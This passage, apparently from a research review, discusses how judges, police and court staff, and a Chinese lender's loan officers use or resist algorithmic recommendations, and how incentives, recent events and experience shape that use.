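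Recent events also influence decisions in ways that a set of unrelated profiles does not capture. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The earlier case gave them no useful information about the next defendant, and the better judges mostly ignored it. This looks like an overreaction to a single outcome, similar to what Green and Chen found when they gave participants feedback after every case, but a judge who sees few successes may take longer to correct it.

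Staff may also use their discretion in ways managers do not see. In interviews and observations at an American police department and a criminal court, Brayne and Christin (2021) found considerable resistance to algorithms. Where organizations did adopt them, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the work, as Lee and colleagues report. A count of overrides would miss changes made before the recommendation appears, such as changes in how staff enter the facts.

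The Chinese lender tried to change its officers' habits through their pay. From July 2024, it evaluated them on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their past approvals, with equal weight on each. Chen and colleagues found that after the change, information about family support and business prospects added more to profit, while hometown ties and weak supervision in remote areas reduced profit less. But falling behind colleagues in approvals, fatigue and what the researchers call algorithm aversion reduced profit more than before.

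This fits the mixed results of laboratory experiments with higher stakes, in which people often worked harder but did not get better at judging when to follow the AI. But the lender's policy changed for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. By the second half of the year, the officers also had more experience with the AI, and the company had separated their department from the one that recruits borrowers. Any of these changes could have affected how the officers used the AI's advice.
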